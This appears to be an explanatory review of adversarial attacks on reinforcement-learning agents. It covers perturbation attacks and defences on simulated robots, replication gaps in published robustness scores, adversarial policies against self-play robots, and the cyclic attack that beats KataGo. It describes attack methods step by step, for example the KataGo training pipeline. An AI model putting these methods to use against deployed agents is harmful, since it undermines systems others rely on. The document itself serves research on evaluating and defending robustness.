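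PA-AD's director chooses fewer numbers than an SA-RL attacker does. On Walker2d it chooses six torques instead of 17 readings, and on Ant it chooses eight instead of 111. For problems with finitely many states and actions, Sun and colleagues proved that a perfect director would produce the worst case. The attack requires the victim's weights, so it doesn't suit an attacker who can only watch. On an ordinary Ant agent, PA-AD reduced the return to −2,580, compared with −872 for SA-RL. On HalfCheetah, SA-RL was the stronger attack, reducing the return to −660, compared with −356 for PA-AD.

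No attack is strongest against every victim. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) lists results for 16 agents from four existing training methods. PA-AD was the strongest attack on seven agents, SA-RL on seven and Robust Sarsa on two. Against the ordinary Hopper agent, SA-RL reduced the return to 79 and PA-AD reduced it to 823, so a paper that used only PA-AD would have reported a return about ten times as high.

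The ranking of attacks also changes with the effort put into each one. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, tuned all three learned attacks heavily and tested them on 24 agents. Robust Sarsa, the oldest, was the strongest against 13 agents, SA-RL against eight and PA-AD against only three, although PA-AD had three times as many attackers as Robust Sarsa. Some margins are tiny, but the result is still surprising because they had already used Robust Sarsa to discard weak agents, which should have favoured agents that resist it.

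### Two evaluation protocols

In their 2021 paper Zhang and colleagues described an unusually thorough protocol. For each training method and environment, they did the following:

1. They trained 21 agents with identical settings.
2. They attacked all 21 with random noise, the critic attack, MAD and Robust Sarsa, and ranked the agents by the lowest of the four returns.
3. They kept the median agent, the eleventh of 21.
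4. They attacked this agent with critics from 30 Robust Sarsa settings. They also used a "snooping" attack, which trains an imitation of the victim on 100 episodes and transfers a MAD attack from the imitation to the victim.
5. They trained 100 to 200 SA-RL attackers against it. The attackers' learning rates ranged from 0.3 to 3 times the rates used in training, and they either stayed constant or shrank over time. The entropy coefficient was 0 or 0.003.
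6. They scored every attack over 50 episodes and reported the lowest average.

Reporting the median agent makes it harder to publish a lucky run, but that agent was the median under weaker attacks. The team ran SA-RL only on that agent, and an agent that ranks eleventh under Robust Sarsa might rank third or nineteenth under a learned attack. The reported return may therefore differ from the median return under SA-RL. Ranking all 21 agents under SA-RL would have meant training 2,100 to 4,200 attackers for every row of the table.

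Andam and colleagues attacked fewer agents, but much harder. They trained agents over a grid of settings with three seeds, selected candidates by their return without an attack, and discarded those that did poorly against 40 Robust Sarsa attackers. They then tested each remaining agent against all 2,328 attackers, and the table shows the one that did best.

| | Zhang and colleagues, 2021 | Andam and colleagues, 2026 |
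|---|---|---|
| Agents trained | 21 with identical settings | A grid of settings, three seeds |
| Agent reported | Median under four weaker attacks | Best under the full attack |
| Robust Sarsa attackers | 30 | 432 |
| SA-RL attackers | 100 to 200 | 600 |
| PA-AD attackers | None (not yet invented) | 1,296 |
| Episodes per attacker | 50 | 1,000 |
| Summary of episodes | Mean | Interquartile mean |

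Andam and colleagues write that each attacker has a different configuration. The grid in their appendix gives 776 configurations, and three seeds for each make 2,328 attackers. The repeated seeds are useful because they give each configuration three chances to train properly, but the search covers a third as many configurations as the main text suggests.

Training the full set of attackers took about 1,382 CPU-hours for one method in one environment: 935 for PA-AD, 275 for SA-RL and 172 for Robust Sarsa. Each PA-AD attacker took 43 minutes, and each of the others took less than half an hour. The victim agents trained in two to three hours. For eight methods in three environments, the attackers took about 33,000 CPU-hours, not counting the time to train the agents or run the attacks used to select them.

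Running this attack on 21 agents instead of one would take about 29,000 CPU-hours for a single method in a single environment, or 19 days on a 64-core machine. Few academic groups have enough compute to do that for a whole table of results, so they have to choose between testing many agents and using many attackers.

### The best agent or the median one

The rule for choosing which agent to score can change the result as much as the attack does. Suppose a method produces agents whose attacked returns follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 600. On average, the best of 21 agents lies about 1,130 above the median, and the best of 72 about 1,430 above it. Training more candidates therefore tends to raise the best agent's score even when the method stays the same, and the search grids of Andam and colleagues differ in size from method to method.

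The best agent's score supports a claim only about that checkpoint, while the median score better predicts what a second team will get from running the training code once. Comparing one paper's median with another paper's best agent favours the second paper, even if both teams attacked equally hard.

Picking the best agent by its attacked return can also favor an agent whose attackers happened to train badly, since attackers vary in how well they train. Using thousands of attackers reduces this risk. A direct check would be to train new attackers, with new seeds, against the chosen agent and report their result.

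The two summaries also measure different things, because an interquartile mean taken over episodes can leave out those in which the attack succeeded. One of Andam and colleagues' Walker2d agents has an interquartile mean of 4,849 under Robust Sarsa with a standard deviation of 2,002, which would fit early falls in a fifth to a quarter of the episodes. The worst case is defined by the mean return, so an interquartile mean is not strictly an upper bound on the worst case and is not directly comparable with the means in older tables.

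### When the lowest score is too low

Taking the lowest of many noisy scores causes an error in the opposite direction. Suppose that 200 attackers are equally strong and that each reduces the victim's true average return to 3,000. The researchers score each attacker on 50 episodes, and returns vary between episodes with a standard deviation of 800. That is a realistic spread: *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) lists many attacked returns on Hopper and Walker2d with standard deviations between 700 and 1,200. The calculation has three steps:

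1. The average over 50 episodes has a standard error of 800/√50 ≈ 113.
2. The lowest of 200 independent draws from a bell curve lies, on average, 2.75 standard errors below the centre.
3. The researchers therefore report about 3,000 − 2.75 × 113 ≈ 2,690, which is 310 too low.

If 3,000 is also the worst case, the published figure is lower than any attacker can achieve, so it is no longer an upper bound on the worst case. A second team that replays the released attacker will probably measure about 3,000 and may wrongly suspect an error.

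The remedy is to score the chosen attacker again on fresh episodes and report only the new average. Luck in the first round then doesn't affect the result. With 1,000 new episodes, the standard error would be 25, and the extra work is small next to the 10,000 episodes the team has already run for the 200 attackers.

Running more episodes per attacker also reduces the error. With 2,328 equally strong attackers and 1,000 episodes each, as in the protocol of Andam and colleagues, the same victim's mean return would be only about 90 too low, despite the much larger number of attackers. The error is even smaller if all the attackers face the same starting positions, or if they differ in strength, because then fewer of them could plausibly produce the lowest score.

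The error grows with the spread between episodes. With 200 attackers and 50 episodes, a victim with a standard deviation of 54 scores about 20 points too low, and one with a standard deviation of 1,256 scores about 490 too low. Both spreads appear in Zhang and colleagues' 2020 results for Walker2d, the smaller for the ordinary agent and the larger for a defended one. Reporting the lowest average without a second scoring can therefore penalise a defence that works in most episodes. Even so, using a weak attack can easily cause a larger error. The ordinary HalfCheetah agent's return was more than 6,000 points higher under random noise than under SA-RL.

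### Choices that change the task

Two teams can run the same attack with the same budget ε and still allow different perturbations. Zhang and colleagues apply the budget to normalised readings. Suppose a joint angle has a standard deviation of 0.2 radians and a velocity has one of 2 metres per second. A budget of 0.05 standard deviations then allows shifts of 0.01 radians and 0.1 metres per second. If a second team applies 0.05 to the raw readings, its attacker can shift the angle five times as far but the velocity only half as far. The scores are not comparable because neither attacker can shift both readings further than the other can.

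Even a stated budget can be ambiguous. The 2020 paper gives ε = 0.075 for Hopper in its main table and ε = 0.05 in an appendix table that repeats the same Robust Sarsa results. One value is presumably a misprint, and a team that used the appendix value would attack with two thirds of the main table's budget.

Learned attackers are usually trained on discounted rewards, whereas tables report the plain sum over the episode. With γ = 0.99, a point the victim loses 500 steps from now counts for less than 1% of one it loses immediately, so the attacker may fail to learn slower attacks that would lower the reported score. The victim's memory also matters, because the argument that turns the attack into an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem assumes that the victim responds only to its current reading. When Zhang and colleagues attacked victims with a memory, they gave the attacker a memory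 too.

A PPO policy outputs an average action and a spread. During training, the agent samples its action from the distribution they define, but at test time researchers often use the average. Sun and colleagues used the average for their MuJoCo victims, and they needed separate versions of PA-AD for victims that sample their actions and for deterministic ones. Andam and colleagues show training curves for agents that sample their actions, but the unattacked returns in their main table come from deterministic agents.

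A toy problem from the 2020 paper shows how much this can matter. It has three states and two actions, and the attacker may disguise any state as any other. The best deterministic policy earns a discounted return of 100 without an attack and 0 under the worst one, because the attacker can always trick it into the wrong action. A policy that ignores its readings and chooses either action with equal probability earns 50 in both cases. No deterministic policy does at least as well as this random one under attack from every starting state. A replication that samples actions from the policy's distribution, where the original used the average action, is therefore attacking a different policy, even if the weights are identical.

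## Do published robustness scores hold up when other researchers repeat them?

Many published scores roughly hold up. Three papers have scored SA-PPO, a defence from 2020, on the same simulated robots with the same perturbation budgets. On Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant, the papers' lowest returns under attack agree to within a factor of 1.5. But on Walker2d, Zhang and colleagues reported 2,908 in 2021, while the two later papers reported 281 and 401.

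The later figures come from *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) and from Andam and colleagues (2026). Both papers propose new defences and retrain older ones for comparison, so their authors had good reason to attack the older defences hard and less reason to tune them well. Both tested the training method by attacking newly trained agents rather than the agents from 2021.

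### Four defences

SA-PPO adds a penalty to the ordinary PPO loss:

loss = L_PPO + κ · average over s of [ max D(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ)), over ŝ in the ε-ball around s ]

D measures how much the policy's choice of action differs between the true reading s and a false reading ŝ, and κ sets the weight of the penalty. The maximum is difficult to compute. Zhang and colleagues used *convex relaxation*, which computes an interval guaranteed to contain the network's output for every reading in the ball. A gradient search with added noise takes less computation but can miss the worst reading.

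RADIAL, which Oikarinen and colleagues published in 2021, uses the same intervals in another way. PPO makes better-than-average actions more likely and worse-than-average actions less likely. RADIAL trains the policy to reduce the PPO loss in a pessimistic case, where an attacker has pushed the good actions to their lowest possible probability and the bad ones to their highest.

ATLA, from a 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues, trains a learned attacker alongside the agent. It repeatedly updates the attacker with the agent fixed, then the agent with the attacker fixed. The stronger versions give the agent a memory (an LSTM network), because a sequence of readings reveals more about the true state than one false reading does. In the paper's small grid world, a planning program found a policy with eight memory states that almost cancelled the attack's effect. ATLA can also include the SA-PPO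 penalty. Its main drawback is the extra simulation needed to train the attacker.

WocaR-RL avoids that cost. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, use convex relaxation to find the set A_adv(s′) of actions that an attacker could provoke in the next state s′. They then train a second critic Q towards the target

y = r + γ · min Q(s′, a), over a in A_adv(s′)

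This critic estimates the return under the worst attack without running an attack. The policy learns to prefer actions that score well both with and without an attacker. WocaR-RL also penalizes changes of action, much as SA-PPO does, but gives more weight to states where the choice of action matters most.

### The scores side by side

The table gives the lowest average return across all the attacks in each paper. The 2021 rows come from Zhang and colleagues, the 2025 rows from *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* and the 2026 rows from Andam and colleagues, who did not test Ant. The budgets are 0.05 for Walker2d, 0.075 for Hopper and 0.15 for the other two robots. The ATLA agents were trained with the SA-PPO penalty except on Walker2d, where both figures are for the version without it.

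| Defence | Year | Walker2d | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (PPO) | 2021 | 1,086 | 636 | −660 | −872 |
| None (PPO) | 2025 | 540 | 871 | −128 | −404 |
| SA-PPO | 2021 | 2,908 | 1,076 | 3,028 | 2,511 |
| SA-PPO | 2025 | 281 | 1,528 | 2,839 | 3,196 |
| SA-PPO | 2026 | 401 | 1,129 | 3,796 | – |
| ATLA | 2021 | 3,219 | 1,772 | 4,806 | 3,765 |
| ATLA | 2025 | 2,359 | 1,806 | 3,504 | 2,408 |
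| WocaR-RL | 2025 | 3,791 | 1,575 | 1,566 | −637 |
| WocaR-RL, own penalty removed | 2026 | 185 | 596 | −89 | – |
| WocaR-RL, SA-PPO penalty instead | 2026 | 4,444 | 1,151 | 4,397 | – |
| RADIAL | 2026 | 543 | 859 | 4,028 | – |
| RADIAL with SA-PPO penalty | 2026 | 3,977 | 1,054 | 4,614 | – |

The broadest claim of these papers, that a defended agent loses less under attack than an ordinary one, mostly holds up. The 2025 paper tested four PPO-based defences on four robots. The defences were the three in the table and a variant of ATLA that trains against the PA-AD attack. The defended agent kept a higher return than ordinary PPO in 14 of the 16 cases, all except SA-PPO on Walker2d and WocaR-RL on Ant.

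The size of the benefit is less stable. ATLA's score on Hopper was within 2% of the original, but its scores on the other three robots were 27% to 36% lower. The ranking also reversed on Ant, where SA-PPO had a higher return than ATLA in 2025.

SA-PPO's Hopper scores agree well across the three papers, and the same attack, SA-RL with an attacker trained by PPO, produced the lowest score in each. The reward may explain part of the agreement. Hopper and Walker2d both give one point per step for staying upright, so an agent that stands still for a full episode scores about 1,000. Attacks that stop the robot without toppling it will produce similar scores even if the agents differ in other ways.

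The 2021 and 2025 scores for SA-PPO on HalfCheetah differ by 189. This difference could easily be due to chance, because the 2025 score averages only 20 episodes with a standard deviation of 1,492, which gives a standard error of about 330.

### Four training runs that changed the Walker2d result

The 2025 figure of 281 for SA-PPO depends on which algorithm trained the attackers. These are the agent's average returns under each attack:

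| Attack | Return on Walker2d |
|---|---|
| None | 4,323 |
| Random noise | 4,320 |
| Maximal action difference | 4,305 |
| Critic attack | 4,162 |
| Robust Sarsa | 4,097 |
| SA-RL, trained with PPO | 4,101 |
| PA-AD, trained with PPO | 3,967 |
| SA-RL, trained with SAC | 293 |
| PA-AD, trained with SAC | 281 |

*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* describes about seventy training runs for the PPO attackers, with varied seeds and settings, but only four for each SAC (soft actor-critic) attack. PPO and SAC are both reinforcement-learning algorithms. PPO learns from each batch of experience and then discards it, while SAC stores past experience and reuses it many times. SAC also rewards the learner for keeping its behaviour varied.

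The standard deviations suggest how the agent failed. Under SA-RL with SAC, the agent scored 293 ± 900 over 20 episodes, which fits 19 early falls scoring about 90 points each and one full walk scoring about 4,200. Under PA-AD with PPO, it scored 3,967 ± 889, which fits 19 full walks and one early fall. If so, a PPO-trained attacker occasionally triggered the same kind of failure but never learned to do it reliably. The SAC-trained attacker may have succeeded because it could learn from the same rare fall many times, although the paper does not test this.

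The conclusion would have been the opposite without the SAC attackers. Zhang and colleagues used neither SAC nor PA-AD in 2021, and under the other attacks in the table, the lowest return is 4,097, 41% above the published 2,908. ATLA shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. Its lowest return under the 2021 attacks is 3,416, slightly above the published 3,219, but the SAC attackers reduced it to 2,359.

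How well SAC trains attackers depends on the environment. In the 2025 paper, it produced the strongest attack against eight of the ten Walker2d agents but only one of the ten Hopper agents. SA-PPO's Hopper agent scored at least 3,278 points against both SAC attacks but only 1,528 against SA-RL with PPO. A team that had replaced PPO with SAC everywhere would have missed this weakness, though it would have found the one on Walker2d.

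The agent also differed from the original. In 2021, SA-PPO used a feedforward network, which has no memory, and computed the penalty with convex relaxation. The 2025 paper used SA-PPO with an LSTM, a combination that does not appear in the 2021 results. Zhang and colleagues thought convex relaxation required too much computation for LSTMs and used the noisy gradient search instead, so the 2025 agent probably trained with that weaker version of the penalty. It may therefore have had weaknesses that the original agent lacked. Running the SAC attackers against a feedforward SA-PPO agent would show whether the network and penalty matter.

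### Why was the 2026 score also low?

Andam and colleagues trained their SA-RL and PA-AD attackers only with PPO, so SAC attackers cannot explain the score of 401 they reported. Several ordinary differences between the papers could have lowered the score.

Andam and colleagues used a feedforward network with two layers of 64 units, the same size as in the original SA-PPO, so an LSTM cannot explain their low score. Memory also did not appear to harm robustness on Walker2d in the 2021 results, where ATLA scored 2,213 without memory and 3,219 with it.

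The 2021 and 2026 agents trained for two million steps, and the 2025 agents trained for five million. Zhang and colleagues found that training ordinary PPO for longer did not help against strong attacks. The stopping point can still matter for a single run. Their ATLA agent on Hopper scored 3,181 under the Robust Sarsa attack after 80% of training and 2,244 at the end.

The older papers used OpenAI Gym, while Andam and colleagues cite Gymnasium without saying which version of Walker2d they used. The friction of the robot's feet differs between Walker2d versions. Andam and colleagues' SA-PPO agent scored 6,129 without an attack, compared with the 4,487 reported in 2021, so the robot may not have been identical.

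Andam and colleagues report an interquartile mean rather than an ordinary mean. Their agent's score under SA-RL is 401, with a standard deviation of 2,097. If the agent either fell early with about 400 points or kept walking and earned about 6,000, a standard deviation that large implies that it survived about one episode in six and that its ordinary mean was about 1,300. By that estimate, the 2021 score is a little over twice theirs, rather than seven times.

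The two papers used different rules to select the agent they report. The 2025 paper reports the agent with median performance out of eight, which may not have typical robustness. Andam and colleagues report their best agent, which should have raised their score. However, they first filtered agents by return without an attack, which could have removed slower but more robust ones.

The weight κ connects this filter to the low score. A larger κ makes the policy smoother but can also make it slow. On Hopper, Zhang and colleagues found that κ = 1 reduced the unattacked return to 1,436, compared with 3,705 for the agent in their main table. They searched values up to 1 and chose the one whose median agent did best under attack. Andam and colleagues searched only up to 0.1 and filtered by unattacked return first. The 2021 paper's list of settings gives no κ for SA-PPO on Walker2d, so anyone repeating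 the experiment has to look for it in the released code.

The 2026 paper's results for RaC-SA, one of Andam and colleagues' new methods, support this explanation. RaC-SA uses essentially the same penalty as SA-PPO, but during training it raises the penalty's weight when the estimated loss under attack exceeds a chosen limit and lowers it when the loss is below that limit. With the same network, training time and attackers, RaC-SA scored 5,763 without an attack and 3,866 under the strongest one. The environment, the network and the strength of the attackers therefore can't by themselves explain SA-PPO's collapse. The most likely cause is the weighting of the penalty, although RaC-SA also combines the gradients differently, and Andam and colleagues may have tuned it more carefully than SA-PPO.

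The score of 401 suggests that SA-PPO is sensitive to its settings on Walker2d, but it is only weak evidence that the 2021 score was wrong.

### An ablation that looks like a failed replication

WocaR-RL has the lowest scores in the 2026 paper. Its return on HalfCheetah fell from 5,666 without an attack to −89 under SA-RL, so a reader might conclude that the defence failed to replicate.

Andam and colleagues' label "WocaR-RL" is misleading because the method they tested includes the original's worst-case critic but not its penalty on changes of action, which Liang and colleagues present as one of three key mechanisms. The experiment is an *ablation*, a test that removes one part of a method to measure what that part contributes. When Andam and colleagues added the SA-PPO penalty, the return under attack on HalfCheetah rose to 4,397. This version is closer to the original, though its penalty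 does not give extra weight to important states.

The 2025 paper offers a better test because it used the original authors' code with the settings they describe. Liang and colleagues had claimed that WocaR-RL's worst-case return on Walker2d was about 20% higher than that of the ATLA variant that trains against PA-AD. WocaR-RL also led on Walker2d in the 2025 results, but by a much larger margin, 3,791 to 1,625. On HalfCheetah and Ant the order reversed, with the ATLA variant ahead by 3,235 to 1,566 and 2,700 to −637.

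SAC attackers also produced WocaR-RL's lowest scores on HalfCheetah and Ant. Without them, its lowest returns would have been 2,630 on HalfCheetah and 896 on Ant, still below the ATLA variant's. These results are the stronger evidence against the claim that WocaR-RL is generally more robust than its predecessors.

*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* also reports an attempt to move WocaR-RL from PPO to SAC. The agents learned well at first, but training collapsed on all four robots as the perturbation budget increased. Tighter convex relaxation did not help. The paper suggests that the worst-case critic became more and more pessimistic because the policy never trained on false readings. This failure shows a limit on where the idea works, but it does not contradict the original results, since Liang and colleagues built their method for other algorithms, including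 PPO.

RADIAL has no comparable test here. Its 2026 scores come from one set of runs, in which it did well on HalfCheetah and poorly on the other two robots. Liang and colleagues warned in 2022 that this type of penalty may not reliably improve the worst case in continuous control.

### An error in the theory behind SA-PPO

The original mathematical argument for SA-PPO's penalty bounds the return that the worst attacker can take away, based on how much the attacker can change the policy's actions. Andam and colleagues found a mistake in the bound's constant.

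Let J(π) be the discounted return without an attack and J(π_wc) the return under the worst one. Let R be the largest possible size of a single reward, and let D be the total variation distance between the attacked and unattacked action probabilities, which runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The 2020 paper gave

J(π) − J(π_wc) ≤ 2 [1 + γ/(1−γ)²] · R · (largest D over all states)

The bound adds two effects. A changed action alters the reward at the current step, and it also alters which states the agent reaches later. The current-step effect can recur at every step of the episode, so its discounted total is 1/(1−γ), where the original has only 1. With the missing factor restored, the sum becomes

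1/(1−γ) + γ/(1−γ)² = 1/(1−γ)²

and the corrected bound is

J(π) − J(π_wc) ≤ 2R/(1−γ)² · (average D over the states the agent visits)

Andam and colleagues also replaced the largest D with the average, which is what the SA-PPO code actually penalises.

With γ = 0.99, the original constant is 19,802R and the corrected one is 20,000R, a difference of 1%. The error does not directly affect the experiments, because researchers choose κ by trial rather than computing it from the bound. The bound motivates the penalty, but it is too loose to certify a robot's score. A discounted return must lie between −100R and 100R, so no attack can lower it by more than 200R, and the formula gives a tighter limit only when D is below 0.01.

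Andam and colleagues derived similar bounds for RADIAL and WocaR-RL, and both bounds include the SA-PPO penalty as a term, which gives a theoretical reason to combine the methods. In their experiments, adding the penalty raised the return of both defences on all three robots under all three types of attack. The experiments are stronger evidence than the bounds, because a smaller upper bound does not guarantee a smaller loss.

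### What the later results mean for the original papers

No one in these papers attacked the actual Walker2d agent behind the 2021 score of 2,908. That score remains a valid measurement of one agent under the attacks of the time. But the later results undermine the broader conclusions that SA-PPO reliably produces agents this robust and that 2,908 is close to the worst-case score.

The original evaluation was careful by the standards of its time, and in some ways by today's. Zhang and colleagues ran hundreds of attackers against a median agent. Like Liang and colleagues, they also published code that others could run, which made the 2025 comparison possible.

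The 2021 paper overstated what its attacks could establish. It says that "the strongest adversary determines the true robustness of an agent", but an attack measures that robustness only if the search has found the strongest adversary. Using PPO for both the agent and the attacker was a natural choice, but SAC had existed since 2018, and the paper points out that any modern reinforcement-learning algorithm could train the attacker. Four SAC runs were enough to show that the search had missed stronger attacks.

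Tests of the newer defences also have gaps. RaC-Radial, Andam and colleagues' best method on Walker2d, scored 4,644 when tested against 2,328 attackers, none of them trained with SAC. VALT-SOFT, the better of the 2025 paper's two new methods on Walker2d, scored 4,981 against a set that included SAC attackers, but only four for each attack.

A related method, VALT-EPS, also depends heavily on one setting, the SA-PPO penalty. On Walker2d it scored 3,442 without the penalty and 323 with it. The main table of *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* reports the more robust version for each robot, chosen using the same attacks that produced the published score. Another team that included the penalty by default could therefore get about a tenth of the published return on Walker2d without any coding error.

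Both later papers tested only simulated robots, so they did not check the Atari scores of these defences. Some Atari defences have proofs that an attacker cannot change particular actions, but Liang and colleagues point out that such proofs do not show that the return is protected. An action that is safe at one step can still lead to a state where the next attack succeeds.

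## What did released agents and code reveal about attacks by opponents?

The Walker2d comparisons used newly trained victims, but research on adversarial policies, which attack by playing against the victim, can mostly reuse the original ones. The best-known victims are agents that other teams had already published, so anyone can download them and train new attackers against them.

### Attacks on published robots

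In 2018 Trapit Bansal and others released the weights of simulated robots that had learned two-player games by *self-play*, here meaning training against older versions of the opponent. Each had trained for between 680 million and 1.36 billion steps. Gleave and colleagues attacked eleven of them in four games. In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to get past a blocker and reach a line. Kick and Defend is a penalty shootout. The other two games are sumo wrestling, one with humanoids and one with four-legged "ants".

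The attacker received a reward only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw. It trained with PPO for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many as the victim. This took about eight hours on four processor cores. The published win rates come from 1,000 games with the best of five attackers.

The normal blocker in You Shall Not Pass stops the runner in 47% of games. The attacker never stood up, but it stopped the runner in 86%. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched. Opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games, so seeing an unusual opponent was not enough to make the runner fall. In Kick and Defend, random and motionless opponents won 30% to 50% of games, so a high win rate for an attacker is less impressive there.

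To find out how the attack worked, Gleave and colleagues "masked" the runner by replacing its view of the opponent's position with a fixed, typical value. As expected, the masked runner did worse against the normal blocker, losing 78% of games instead of 47%, but it won 99% of games against the attacker. The attacker had therefore been winning because of what the runner saw, not by getting in its way.

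### A reimplementation with mixed results

An undated web article, *Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describes repeating these attacks on the same downloaded victims with a newer PPO library. In You Shall Not Pass, the new attacker won 71% of games, compared with 86% for the original. The victim, a runner, still lost about half its games to the normal blocker and won 98% against a random opponent, so the victim and the simulator were probably working as before. The gap more likely comes from differences in how the attackers were trained. The original attacker was also the best of five, which would have raised its win rate, and the article does not mention a similar selection.

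The attack failed against the sumo ants, against which the original attackers had also done poorly. The article reports that the attack won 70%, 12% and 36% of games against the three humanoid wrestlers, below the original 88%, 62% and 45%. These figures may be unreliable, because in the article's appendix the first wrestler wins 37% of games against its attacker, so the attacker could have won at most 63%, not 70%.

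A difference in the rules may explain part of the sumo results. In the appendix, the first wrestler beats a randomly moving opponent in only 7% of games. Such an opponent soon falls over, and Bansal's original rules counted a fall before any contact as a draw. Gleave and colleagues changed this rule so that the player left standing wins. If the reimplementation kept the original rule, an attacker that made the wrestler fall without touching it would only have drawn.

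The masking result was reproduced in You Shall Not Pass, where the masked runner won 99% of games against the attacker. In the other games, masking made the victims play worse even against normal opponents. In Kick and Defend, for example, the first victim's win rate against its normal opponent fell from 58% to 4%. The article attributes this to the reimplementation keeping the masked position constant, whereas the original code updated it as the victim moved. The original paper describes the masked value as static, so a team working only from the paper would probably also have kept it constant. The claim that attackers win through the victim's observations is therefore well supported for You Shall Not Pass and less so for the other games.

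*Imitating Opponent to Win* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2022) describes attackers trained using a second network that imitates the victim and predicts its moves. In the same four games, these attackers did better than those from earlier methods. But Bui and colleagues counted wins and draws together, while Gleave and colleagues counted a draw as a failure, so their percentages are not directly comparable, especially in sumo, where draws can be common.

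### Retrained robots and new attackers

Gleave and colleagues also tried to repair the runner by training it further against the attacker, whose win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. But the runner lost its ability to play against the normal blocker. Training against both opponents worked better, although the normal blocker's win rate still rose from 48% to 57%. New attackers trained against the two repaired runners won at least as often as the first attacker had, but in a different way, by lying where the runner would trip over them.

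Stopping the test after the first step would have made the defence look successful. In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) point out that a 2021 study by Guo and others stopped there and never trained an attacker against the repaired victims.

Czempin and Gleave trained their own victims against a population of opponents in two simpler games. For each setting, they trained five victims from different seeds and three attackers per victim. In Laser Tag, where two players on a grid tag each other with light beams, some victims trained by ordinary self-play resisted attack and others did not. In Simple Push, the attack worked only after they added a channel for the players to exchange meaningless tokens. This supports the idea that agents with more inputs are easier to attack.

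Population training increased the average number of training steps attackers needed to beat the victims, though the results were noisy. With a population of 80 opponents, this defence needs 81 times as much training as self-play for the same number of victim steps.

### Beating KataGo

The robots played worse than humans, so their weaknesses might have come from limited skill. Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) by attacking KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. In this board game, two players take turns placing stones to surround territory, and a player captures a group of stones by filling the last empty points next to it. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then looks ahead. Researchers measure the search in *visits*, roughly the number of positions examined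 before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman beyond about 128 visits.

KataGo's developer, David Wu, had released its code, its weights and checkpoints from throughout its training. The attack used all three:

1. The attacker, a new network with random weights, plays against a frozen copy of KataGo.
2. To choose a move, the attacker looks ahead with its own network for its own moves and KataGo's network for the replies.
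3. KataGo's training code, adapted for the purpose, updates the attacker using only the attacker's own moves.
4. When the attacker wins often enough, the program switches to a later KataGo checkpoint, and eventually gives KataGo more search.

The old checkpoints were useful because a random player loses almost every game against the finished KataGo and has little to learn from.

The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer rules KataGo used. Wang and colleagues wrote a patch that prevents such passes, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 test games. They repeated the training against the patched version and got the *cyclic attack*. In this attack, the attacker lets KataGo form a ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds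 the ring and captures it. KataGo's predicted chance of winning usually stays above 99% until shortly before the capture.

This attacker won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo playing without search. When KataGo used 4,096 visits, the attacker won 95.7% of games against the patched version and 97.3% against the original. The original still lost 36 of 50 games (72%, 95% interval about 58% to 84%) with 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

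Wang and colleagues also checked that their attacker was weak at Go, since beating KataGo by playing better would not be an attack. A novice on the team beat the attacker, and a public bot running it on the KGS Go server played over 2,300 games and ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

Training the attacker took 2,223 GPU-days on Nvidia V100s. Wang and colleagues estimated this at 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, while a later paper from an overlapping team gives 10%. Both papers use the same figure for the attacker, and the percentages differ because the estimate for KataGo changed.

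### Other programs and a human player

Without further training, the attacker won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. It was still predicting KataGo's replies, so its predictions were often wrong. These win rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat these programs. The samples are too small to tell which program is more vulnerable.

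Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the strategy from the game records and played it without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on KGS, a version of KataGo run by someone else. He also won after giving it a nine-stone handicap, which would let a human professional beat practically anyone. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero even when they used 100,000 visits. Wang and colleagues report that other people have since used the attack against KataGo, ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai.

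Pelrine's games rule out several errors that rerunning the code could have repeated. For example, a bug in the program that ran the matches could have produced false wins for the attacker, but it could not have affected games on a public server. The result also does not depend on the attacker's weights or random seed.

The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lists individual games with the winner, the score difference and a file to download. Anyone who knows Go can step through a game and find the moves that would have saved KataGo's stones. These records show that KataGo makes the blunder, but they are not always a random sample, so estimating how often it happens requires new games.

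### Three defences and the attacks that beat them

In December 2022 Wu changed KataGo's training so that 0.08% of games started from positions where a cyclic attack was already under way. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that by May 2023 KataGo beat the original attacker in 1,882 of 2,000 games, even without search. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of 400 games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits.

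In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two others. In *iterated adversarial training*, they alternately trained KataGo against the latest attacker and the attacker against the latest KataGo, for nine rounds. They also replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. Wu had suggested that convolutional networks learn a local rule and so might misjudge large ring-shaped groups.

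| Victim | Attack | Victim's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training as share of victim's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
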